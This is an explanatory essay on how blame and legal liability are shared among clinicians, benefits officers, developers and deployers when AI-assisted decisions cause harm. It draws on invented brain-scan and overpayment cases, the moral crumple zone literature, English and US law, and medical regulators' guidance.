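# Who is blamed when a human-AI team errs in clinical and benefits decisions

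## How people and software share a decision, and what blame means

Hospitals and benefits agencies increasingly rely on decision-support tools, software that flags, scores or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. For example, a radiologist may open a scan that a program has already marked as suspicious, or a benefits officer may open a file because a program gave it a high risk score. When the resulting decision harms someone, several parties have contributed to it: the frontline decision-maker (the clinician or officer who signed it), the developer (which built the tool) and the deployer (the hospital, insurer or agency that installed the tool and set the conditions of its use). Patients and claimants are sometimes blamed too, for what they did or failed to report. Scholars, courts and the public disagree about which of them should be held responsible. According to one prominent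 view, blame falls on the nearest human even when that person could have done little to prevent the failure, a pattern called the "moral crumple zone". Others reply that whoever signs a decision should be responsible for it.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72 per cent of US physicians reported using AI for at least one task in their practice, up from 48 per cent in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81 per cent also includes the 9 per cent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Much of this use is for paperwork and reading. Only 17 per cent used AI to assist diagnosis, where a wrong output can most directly hurt a patient. The physicians ranked clear liability rules first among seven regulatory measures that would raise their trust in AI.

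Some of the best current figures on benefits concern SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, surveyed the state agencies in May and June 2026 with their membership association, APHSA. According to APHSA's *State strategies to improve SNAP payment accuracy*, 16 of the 39 states that answered already used tools that flag high-risk cases for extra review, and 15 more were considering them. In response to a separate question about predictive analytics for finding such cases, 21 of 38 states answered yes. Neither question separates AI from simpler software. The states have a financial motive, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, because a 2025 law will eventually make most states whose payment error rate reaches 6 per cent pay between 5 and 15 per cent of the cost of benefits. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 per cent.

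### Two invented cases

In the brain-scan case, a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after a fall, and a technician scans her head. The hospital runs an AI tool that checks every head scan for bleeding, moves suspicious ones to the top of the reading list and outlines the suspect area. A radiologist reads the scan, accepts or rejects the tool's flag, and signs the report that the emergency doctors will act on.

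In the overpayment case, an agency's system compares what claimants said they earned with what employers reported to the tax office. It lists a part-time warehouse worker as overpaid by about three months' benefit. A benefits officer opens the file, sees the total beside a button to confirm it, and sends the man a letter demanding the money back. The system might be AI or ordinary data-matching software. Several of the best-known benefits failures involved ordinary software, and the division of labour between officer and system looks much the same either way.

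### Who controls each step

The chain begins with data. The developer of the brain-scan tool chose the scans to train it on. If few came from elderly patients, the tool may do badly on this elderly patient's scan, and nobody in the reading room can see that. In the overpayment case, the figures come from employers and the claimant, and the agency decides which databases to join and how. If the warehouse filed the same wages under two trading names, the total is wrong before the officer opens the file.

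The model, which turns data into a score or a finding, belongs to the developer. The deployer chooses the model, can test it locally and can switch it off, but some deployers barely exercise that control. The lawyer Kevin De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm (ordinary software, not AI) that set the hours of home care people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. De Liban says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically.

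A tool of this kind typically produces a score, and someone has to pick the cut-off above which the score becomes a flag. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 head scans show a bleed. At one cut-off, the tool flags 45 of the 50, along with 95 of the 950 healthy scans. At a lower cut-off, it flags 49 of the 50, but also 190 healthy scans. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed bleeds from five to one, but raises the share of flags that are false from about two in three to about four in five. Whoever sets the cut-off is choosing between missed bleeds and false alarms, and the radiologist has to work with that choice. Often the developer supplies a default and the hospital doesn't change it. In Nevada's SNAP system, according to Blake, potential errors get a risk score and caseworkers start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. How far down the list they get presumably depends on how many caseworkers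 the state employs, so the staffing budget acts as a kind of cut-off.

The next step is the display, which the developer and deployer both control. The radiologist may see the outline before looking at the scan or only afterwards. The officer's screen may show the underlying wage records or just the total, and may require one click to confirm a debt but a written justification to reject it. These details can affect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking.

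The frontline decision-maker acts only at this point, within whatever time the employer allows. Institutions put great weight on this step. Blake quotes a state spokesperson on Michigan's tool for checking SNAP cases before approval: "The eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision." The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, the figure a specialist would most want when deciding how far to trust a flag.

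British officials are similarly careful in describing what AI does. The Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model that picks claims to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Four weeks earlier, in a written answer in the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department told an MP that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Both statements can be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation and staff decide whether one leads to the other. But the word "directly" is important, since a claim that isn't selected for review is less likely to reach an investigator.

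Finally, someone may still be able to correct the error. The warehouse worker can appeal, but he can contest only what the agency discloses in its letter. A patient has no comparable appeal. A second reader or an emergency doctor who distrusts the report has to correct the error within hours, and the hospital decides whether either is available.

Fault can enter at any of these points. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of medico-legal problems, lists poor training data, flawed local integration, inadequate procurement and negligent interpretation among the possible causes of a single injury, alone or combined. Health Education England, the English health service's training body, adds the people who validated and approved the tool for clinical use to those who may be at fault. It argues that when nobody can explain how an algorithm reached its prediction, the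 clinician cannot reasonably be accountable for the prediction, but may still be accountable for the decision made with it.

### Three kinds of error

| Error | Brain-scan case | Overpayment case |
|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | The tool outlines a harmless calcium deposit as a bleed. The radiologist agrees, doctors stop the woman's blood thinner, and she has a stroke. | The system counts one job twice. The officer confirms the debt, and the man repays money he never owed. |
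| Overriding right advice | The tool outlines a real bleed. The radiologist takes it for a flaw in the image and reports a normal brain. The woman collapses at home. | The system finds a real overpayment. The officer dismisses it as a payroll mix-up, the overpayments run on for a year, and the man ends up with a far larger debt. |
| Shared miss | The tool raises no flag on a thin bleed, and the radiologist does not see it either. | The agency pays the man too little because his file omits his second child. The system searches only for overpayments, and the officer renews the award unchanged. |

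An override, a person's decision to depart from the tool's advice, leaves a record of both the tool's flag and the signed decision that contradicts it. Of the three errors, it is the only one in which the tool worked, so it gives the developer and deployer their best defence. That defence is incomplete, because a hospital that lets a tool raise nine false alarms for every true one has some part in the error when a tired radiologist dismisses the true one.

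It is harder to distinguish following wrong advice from a shared miss. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* describes a hypothetical case in which a physician suspects an abnormality, the AI indicates none, and the physician withdraws the finding to match. That physician followed wrong advice, but the file would show no flag and a normal report, just as it would if both the physician and the AI had missed the abnormality. Unless the software stores drafts, only the physician knows which happened. The two cases differ morally because only the physician who followed the advice had formed a correct judgement and then given it up.

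In benefits work, an error that both the worker and the software miss can stay hidden for years, because people who receive too little often do not know it. Official statistics may not reveal it either. A finance writer whom Blake interviewed points out that the main SNAP error rate leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turned down; the government measures those mistakes separately. A state could therefore improve its main error rate while still wrongly denying benefits to eligible families.

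### What it means to blame someone

Blame takes several forms, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. Suppose the woman in the brain-scan case dies after the shared miss, and the hospital is in England.

Moral blame is the judgement that someone acted wrongly and deserves reproach, whether or not a court is involved. Philosophers usually say it depends on whether the person had control over what happened and whether they knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The woman's family may well blame the radiologist, whose name is on the report. A colleague who knows how many scans the radiologist had read that night might blame the hospital instead.

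Civil liability is a legal duty to compensate. *High-reward, high-risk technologies*, a paper on AI in healthcare, notes that it mainly serves to repair the harm, whereas criminal law also punishes and protects society from a repetition. If the family sues and wins, the hospital trust that employs the radiologist will ordinarily pay, and the radiologist may pay nothing.

In disciplinary cases, the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, considers whether the doctor is fit to continue practising, so a single missed bleed in an otherwise sound career may well bring no sanction. The council has no power over the developer's engineers, who need no medical licence to build the tool. Criminal prosecution is even less likely. Gross negligence manslaughter, the usual charge when a patient dies through a doctor's carelessness, requires a breach so bad that a jury considers it criminal.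 Failing to see a thin bleed that the software also missed would rarely come close to that standard.

Political accountability means that those in charge must explain themselves to legislators, the press or voters, and may lose their posts. If it turns out that nobody tested the tool on thin bleeds before the trust bought it, the chief executive will have to explain why, and perhaps so will the minister who paid for the tool.

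After a single death, the family may be angry with the radiologist, the trust may have to pay, and a minister may face awkward questions, while no one loses a licence or stands trial. An experiment in which strangers rate a doctor's fault measures only the first of these. In the overpayment case, the person harmed may be the first to be blamed. A demand for repayment can imply that the claimant misreported his earnings, and if the agency suspects intent, he could be the first person to face prosecution.

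### The law in brief

Most claims over medical harm are in negligence, where the claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and harm. How these apply to AI is largely untested, and Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that few AI liability cases have reached a court. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement of how it expects English courts to proceed, but the statement does not bind any court.

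A radiologist owes the patient the same duty of care with or without AI. It is less certain whether the developer owes the patient a duty. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises the taskforce's view that the maker of a narrow tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. The maker of a general-purpose model on which others built the tool probably owes no duty for uses it could not foresee.

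Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution legally required of a reasonable professional in the same position. English courts ask whether a responsible body of the profession would have done the same (the Bolam test) and whether that practice withstands logical analysis (the Bolitho qualification). A radiologist who accepts an AI tool's output without any oversight is likely to be in breach. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) uses the taskforce's example of a radiologist and a cancer-detection system to show that a radiologist who doesn't use an effective tool may also be in breach.

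Causation usually depends on whether the harm would have happened without the breach. If surgeons could not have saved the woman even with a correct report, the radiologist's mistake did not legally cause her death. AI makes this test harder to apply when nobody can reconstruct why the tool produced its output. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce suggested judges could draw inferences against a defendant whose failure to keep records created the uncertainty.

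Two further doctrines move liability away from the individual. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in their work, which is why the trust pays for the radiologist's negligence. This doctrine does not make the trust liable for the tool, because the tool is not an employee and AI has no legal personality. The trust may still be liable under the second doctrine, which holds that a hospital owes its patients a duty it cannot delegate. The taskforce considers that an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool it bought, even if it took every reasonable step. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

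Under product liability, a maker or seller is liable for harm caused by a defective product, and the claimant may not have to prove carelessness. The law in England has a large gap because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, and the brain-scan tool is pure software. The Law Commission is reviewing this gap. The European Union has already extended product liability to software, including AI, through directive 2024/2853, according to *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

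Benefits law works differently because the warehouse worker mainly wants a different decision. He would ordinarily appeal to a tribunal or hearing officer, who looks at the facts afresh and can cancel the debt. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare payments. In judicial review, the judge decides only whether the agency acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, and does not redo the sums. But he can also use judicial review to challenge the agency's method, so a ruling against counting jobs twice would help everyone whose wages the system had doubled.

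Neither remedy makes the officer pay. Official immunity shields public servants from personal liability for many things they do in office. In the United States, qualified immunity protects an official from damages unless the official violated a constitutional or statutory right that was already clearly established. English courts reach a similar result through negligence law. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, in the late 1980s, the Court of Appeal held that an officer who had refused a man unemployment benefit owed him no duty of care, partly because the man had a statutory right of appeal. The warehouse worker can therefore win his appeal and recover his money without any court considering who was at fault.

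## The view that blame lands unfairly on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, people tend to blame the operator closest to the failure, even if that operator had limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that in an automated system, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, which can happen by accident or by design.

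### Control moved and responsibility stayed

Elish's clearest example is aviation. An Airbus pilot's controls send instructions to a computer, which moves the wing surfaces and in normal conditions blocks any manoeuvre that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. Much of the control has therefore passed to the software and to the engineers and managers behind it. But a US federal regulation, unchanged for decades, still makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it.

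Certification widens the mismatch because it covers only the software. US regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over when something goes wrong. According to decades of research on how humans work with machines, people take over badly because their attention drifts while the automation is in charge and their skills fade with disuse. But if the autopilot hands over on time and the pilot fails, the failure is officially the pilot's alone. The same could happen in a hospital. If the developer tests a scan-reading tool on its own and nobody tests how radiologists perform with it, an error the two make together will look like the radiologist's.

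Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer. She studies how the public perceives blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves aside theories of legal liability. She treats automation, robots and AI as points on one spectrum. Two of her main cases, Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, involved automation but not AI.

### A test that can fail

Elish's definition can be split into three claims, and a case is a moral crumple zone only if all three hold. Without that requirement, the term could apply to any operator who gets blamed, even one who deserves it.

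| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Blame concentrates on one person (or one crew) | The press, prosecutors or a regulator single out the operator | Several parties share the blame, or most of it falls on a company |
| That person had little practical control over the failure | The operator lacked the information, time or authority to prevent it | A reasonably careful person in the same seat would probably have prevented it |
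| Parties with more control escape | Those who designed, bought or staffed the system face no comparable consequence | A court, a regulator or the public holds them to account |

The answers can differ between moral, civil and criminal blame, and they can change over the years.

In March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were trying to clear a clogged pipe when they accidentally cut off the flow of water to the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left a valve shut after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that it was closed. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they turned off the emergency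 pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". The presidential commission wrote that without human failures it would have been a minor incident. Elish draws attention to the design of the control room and to managers who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. The operators clearly had little control in one important sense, since they made wrong decisions from wrong information. It is less clear that anyone else escaped blame. The commission also described systemic problems and called for better design, and Elish reports no penalty that the operators suffered and the managers avoided. She does document that a popular story about the operators outlasted the experts' more complicated account.

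Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly without the usual protection against stalling. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The cockpit design made this mistake harder to discover because neither pilot could feel the other's control movements. Once the nose had risen far enough, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

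American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. But Elish concedes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, so the claim that they had little control is only partly true.

The claim that others escaped blame looked stronger in 2023, when a French court acquitted both Air France and Airbus. In May 2026, 17 years after the crash, an appeals court convicted them of manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). Both companies had blamed pilot error. Prosecutors had focused on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009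 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The fine was only €225,000 each, and both companies said they would appeal. If the verdict survives, Elish's best-known example will no longer be a case in which others escaped criminal liability.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber quickly settled with her family, as Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* records. When Elish wrote, the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced possible charges. Prosecutors later brought criminal charges against her alone, not Uber. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

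It is harder to say whether Vasquez had little control. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking and relied on Vasquez to intervene, but she was looking down until about a second before impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, which counts against the claim that she had little control. But they also called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had done too little to counter it. The answer therefore depends on whether control means being able to prevent this collision or being able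 to stay alert through hours in which nothing happens. The same question arises for a radiologist worn down by false alarms.

Elish also gives a medical example in which blame did not fall on the nearest people, the technicians. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine run by ordinary software, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error implying that it had not, so the technician gave another. A *New York Times* headline attributed a death to "computer mistake," and lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

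Elish infers that moral crumple zones are more likely after a sudden, highly publicised accident than after harm that comes to light slowly, as it did in this case. It also mattered that the technicians could not see the malfunction and that the machine had not worked as its designers intended. If this is right, radiologists are exposed to blame, because a tool that misses a bleed due to its cut-off has worked as designed. Benefits officers may be safer, because wrongly calculated debts tend to surface slowly and in large numbers, which directs attention to the agency.

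### The clinician as a liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, carried Elish's concern into medical law. A heat sink is a part that draws unwanted heat away from another component. In their comparison, the heat is legal liability for an AI system's errors, and the clinician absorbs it on behalf of the people who designed, bought and installed the system. (Tom Lawton, a doctor who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink".)

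In one example, an AI tool recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The clinician examines and talks to the patient, then accepts the recommendation or makes a different decision. The tool may be less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, but the clinician may not know what data the developer trained it on and cannot inspect its reasoning. Forming an independent view first helps only if the tool's recommendation matches it. Otherwise, the clinician must choose between a recommendation they cannot examine and their own judgement, which they now have reason to doubt.

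Lawton and colleagues explain why the law may not excuse someone in that position. Injured patients have good reason to sue whoever is easiest to sue successfully. To win a product liability claim against the developer, a patient must identify and prove a defect in an opaque program, which requires expensive expertise even where the law covers software. A negligence claim against the clinician is familiar and needs less evidence. The employer pays through vicarious liability, so the patient can be confident of getting the money, but the clinician must first be found at fault. The clinician can seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 Act, but must also prove the developer liable, and the developer may have excluded such claims by contract.

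Unlike Elish's crumple zone, which works once, in a crash, a heat sink works continuously, just as a clinician may worry about liability even in consultations where nothing goes wrong. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because a heat sink takes heat away from the component it protects, while a finding against a clinician does not in itself release the developer. Courts can hold both liable for the same harm. With the employer paying the damages, the clinician is left with the finding of fault and the distress. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in patient safety incidents can suffer depression, post-traumatic stress and even suicide.

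Their argument rests on legal rules rather than decided cases, and their real-life example comes from Tesla collisions in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. English law may also be moving away from the position they describe. If the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is right about a trust's own duty to its patients, someone harmed by a faulty tool could recover damages from the trust without proving a case against the clinician.

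Clinicians expect to be held liable. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports simulated consultations in diabetes and obstetrics, in which NHS clinicians used a mocked-up AI tool and actors played the patients. Both groups agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. The MPS Foundation, which funded the study, belongs to an organisation that defends doctors against claims. Courts may decide otherwise, but clinicians' expectations still matter because worried clinicians may switch the tool off.

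### Why blame would settle on the nearest person

The nearest person probably gets blamed partly because the last human act is easy to see. After the Tempe crash, television channels repeatedly showed a clip of Vasquez glancing down and then gasping. Nobody had comparable footage of the decision to disable the Volvo's brakes. In a hospital, the radiologist's name is on the report, while the choice of cut-off may be recorded only in a settings file that the family never sees.

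The law also tends to focus on an individual. In the University of Miami School of Law conference abstract *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, Elish observes that both intuition and law "want someone to take the blame" after an accident. In English medical negligence, for example, a claim traditionally begins with one professional's mistake, even when the employer will pay.

Contracts and official rules then reserve the final decision for the user. NHS England's guidance, for example, requires a healthcare professional to make it. Developers have a commercial reason to agree. Lawton and colleagues point out that a tool positioned as support for clinicians reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one positioned as diagnostic. In 2015, Tesla considered a similar arrangement, in which drivers would approve each automatic lane change by operating the turn signal. A benefits officer's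 click on a "confirm" button may likewise be a real check or merely a transfer of responsibility.

Finally, institutions protect their systems. Early coverage of Three Mile Island drew on press releases from the plant's managers, and Air France and Airbus spent years blaming the pilots. An organisation can retrain or dismiss one employee fairly easily, but admitting that a tool is unsafe may mean withdrawing it everywhere and reopening thousands of earlier decisions.

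These causes would direct blame towards the nearest person whether or not they deserved it, so a claim that the blame is unfair also needs evidence that the person had little control.

### The view that nobody can fairly be blamed

Elish assumes that someone other than the operator had more control. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over some machines to deserve blame for what they do. He started from the usual conditions for moral blame, which are knowledge and control. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the results if it behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

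Machines that learn in use do not fit this arrangement because they change their own rules as they run. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Nobody programmed it to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

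One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. Matthias concludes that the programmer cannot justly be blamed for a false alarm. That may be right, but the designers did choose how to trade missed cancers against false alarms. If they chose well, nobody is at fault, even though the designers had control over that trade-off.

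Matthias notes in a footnote that a human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he sets this case aside because the cancer software was meant for places with no expert available. Such human review is now common in hospitals and benefits offices, so his argument does not apply directly where a clinician or officer signs the decision. It could be extended to cases where the person signing cannot tell a good output from a bad one, because their signature then closes the responsibility gap only formally.

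In *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that people who suffer harm want a culprit to punish, but a robot is not a suitable one and its makers may not be culpable enough. He warned that this "retribution gap" might lead people to scapegoat someone who does not deserve punishment. Such scapegoating could create a moral crumple zone.

Both gaps have critics. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued that responsibility takes several forms and that existing practices are flexible enough to deal with harm caused by machines. Steven Kraaijeveld, in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), accepted that people feel the desire to punish but denied that it justifies punishment when no one is clearly to blame. Kraaijeveld argued that people should learn to control the desire, much as they should control an unwanted bias.

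A simpler reply starts from Matthias's concession that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings. Likewise, a hospital can predict that a tool will misread some scans, even if it cannot predict which ones, and the hospital chose to install it. Matthias later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

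Elish and Matthias therefore disagree mainly about cases in which nobody further up the chain could have foreseen or prevented the harm. Someone could have done so with Uber's disabled brakes and with the sensors that Airbus already knew could ice up. That might not be true of a brain-scan tool that misses a bleed for a reason no reasonable testing would have revealed. Both would call it unfair to blame a radiologist who had no way of catching the error. Elish's account would direct attention to the developer and the hospital, while Matthias's would imply that there may be no one to blame.

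### The machine as scapegoat

Another rival view is that people shift blame onto the machine. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had 113 students text a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Each pair had to agree on which five of nine people would get a place in a lifeboat. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, a now-discontinued app that suggested AI-generated replies. The partner followed a script that either let the pair agree or prevented agreement. The students then divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages.

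When the conversation failed, students using WhatsApp assigned 83.5 per cent of the responsibility to their partner, on average. Those using Allo assigned 64.0 per cent to their partner and some to the AI, even though the partner had used none of the AI's suggested replies. The share students assigned to themselves did not differ significantly between the two apps. Hohenstein and Jung had predicted that the partner would receive more of the blame when AI was present.

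The study analysed only 24 failed conversations for each app. Only the Allo group could assign responsibility to an AI, so part of the shift may come from having a third option. The human still received most of the blame. The setting was also very different from a hospital, since nobody was hurt and the partner had no professional duty.

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues report two studies with 399 participants, which found that people treat a message labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. If the same holds for medical decisions, a doctor who follows a tool's bad advice may seem less careless than one who makes the same mistake alone.

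In government, officials can use the machine as a more deliberate excuse. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 listed "blaming the computer" among four barriers to accountability in computing. The political scientist Christopher Hood, in *The Blame Game* (2011), described how officials avoid blame by delegating decisions or by following fixed rules that leave them no discretion. Software can help them do both. When an agency tells the warehouse worker "the system calculated your debt," it explains the debt without identifying anyone he can hold responsible.

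An agency that blames the software to protect itself and its officer seems to be doing the reverse of creating a moral crumple zone, where it can blame the officer to protect the software. The agency escapes blame in both cases. But blaming the computer does not always let everyone off. The company that made the Therac-25 faced lawsuits after the machine's "computer mistake".

The views differ over what happens to the frontline decision-maker when AI enters the decision. Hohenstein and Jung's result suggests that the person's share of blame falls. Elish claims that people receive more blame than their control warrants, which can be true even if they would have received more without the machine. Suppose a radiologist would take 80 per cent of the blame for a missed bleed when working alone, and 60 per cent when working with a tool. Sixty per cent is still too much if the bleed was almost impossible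 to see in the time allowed, but it may be too little if any careful radiologist would have seen it. An experiment that measures only blame cannot distinguish between these cases.

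## The view that the person who decides should answer for the decision

Elish argues that the person nearest to an error often takes the blame for other people's failures. Medical regulators in several countries still hold an older view, that whoever makes a decision should answer for it, whatever software they used. People who hold this view can accept that developers and hospitals may also be at fault, but they think the radiologist or benefits officer still has a duty to reach their own judgement.

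### Why a person should answer

Someone harmed by a decision usually wants an explanation as well as compensation. The family in the brain-scan case can ask the radiologist what the scan seemed to show and why the tool's flag did not change the report. The developer can say how often its tool is right across thousands of scans, but nobody there has looked at this patient. If an officer has to give the warehouse worker reasons for the debt, the worker may notice that they count one job twice.

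Professionals also accept this duty when they take up their work. A medical licence lets a doctor prescribe drugs and operate, and in exchange the doctor agrees to use independent judgement and defend it before a regulator. Doctors have long answered for decisions based on laboratory tests they could not repeat, so a scan-reading tool may seem like one more test. But this consent has limits. A radiologist who qualified in 2005 agreed to answer for reading scans, but may have had no say in whether the hospital installed a program to read them first.

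Another argument is that accountability motivates care, because a radiologist who faces no consequences for a missed bleed has less reason to look twice. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task with an imperfect automated aid. Those who expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors through trusting the aid. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied the threat of lawsuits, which those volunteers did not face, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). They used a rule that stops American service members on active duty from suing over treatment in military hospitals. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. Neither study tested clinicians using AI, but they suggest that having to explain a decision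 may improve care more than the threat of a lawsuit does.

In England, hospital doctors rarely pay damages themselves. NHS Resolution, which covers negligence claims against the English health service, indemnifies employees even when they use AI in unapproved ways, though it does not cover the defence of criminal charges. Hospital doctors mainly risk losing their reputation and their licence to practise, so the regulators' position matters a good deal.

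### What regulators tell clinicians

*Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the General Medical Council's undated guidance for the UK, holds doctors "responsible for the decisions they take when using new technologies like AI". The council expects them to discuss the technology and its uncertainties with patients, report incidents in which software endangers someone, and raise concerns about tools that seem unsafe. It also expects anyone who created, tested or updated a tool, whether a developer, an employer or a doctor, to remain responsible for that work. This division of responsibility is sensible, but the council can enforce it only against the clinicians it licenses.

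American guidance assigns more responsibility to the doctor. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the 71 boards that regulate physicians in the United States. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and "accountable for any harms that occur". The policy is nonbinding, as the legal publisher JD Supra notes, and the boards themselves hold the power to discipline physicians.

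Under the policy, the closer a tool's function comes to practising medicine, the more closely a board should scrutinise the physician who used it. A physician who follows the tool needs a reason beyond its recommendation, and without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who overrides it should record why and be ready to defend the choice if the patient does badly. Even when a tool is too complex to trace step by step, the FSMB expects the physician to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how it reached its output. Health Education England is more lenient on this point.

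The federation also wants hospitals to train physicians and give them performance reports on each tool, and it wants tools that boards can audit. State boards don't regulate hospitals' purchasing or software, so a physician may have to meet the policy's demands without this help. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (FSMB, 2026) addresses AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician. With such tools, it may be hard to identify a physician who made the decision.

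Ireland's Medical Council also holds that doctors "ultimately remain responsible for their clinical decisions", according to The Irish Times' *AI use by doctors brings ‘significant’ challenges, says Medical Council* (2025). The Medical Council of New Zealand takes the same position in its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care*. These statements don't specify how far a clinician should trust a particular recommendation. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, acknowledged in 2026 that guidance for professionals who use AI was limited.

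Regulators still receive few complaints about clinicians' use of AI. According to the trade journal HSJ (2026), the General Medical Council received eight complaints in 2025 about doctors' allegedly inappropriate use of AI, and six more in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at triage and investigated the other two, one of which it has since closed. The nursing regulator had received five referrals since the start of 2025, one of which led to a full investigation. "Inappropriate use" could cover many things besides relying on a faulty recommendation, so these figures are weak evidence about who takes the blame for a tool's errors.

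### Bolam, Bolitho and the more accurate machine

In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, the Oxford legal scholar Amelie Berz (2026) argues that under English law, a radiologist who overrides an AI tool and turns out to be wrong is not certain to lose in court, even if the tool is more accurate than most radiologists. Her argument builds on the two cases behind the Bolam test and the Bolitho qualification.

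In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy after doctors gave him no relaxant drug and did not hold him down. Medical practice varied, and the hospital won because a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. On its own, this test would let a profession protect an outdated habit. In *Bolitho* (1997), a case about doctors' failure to put a breathing tube into a child who later died, the House of Lords added that the professional opinion must have a logical basis. The defendants won that case too, but a GP lost under the same requirement in *Marriott* (1999). The GP had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital, where doctors could have investigated further. The risk of a bleed was small, but the possible harm was so grave that the court found the GP negligent despite expert support for the decision.

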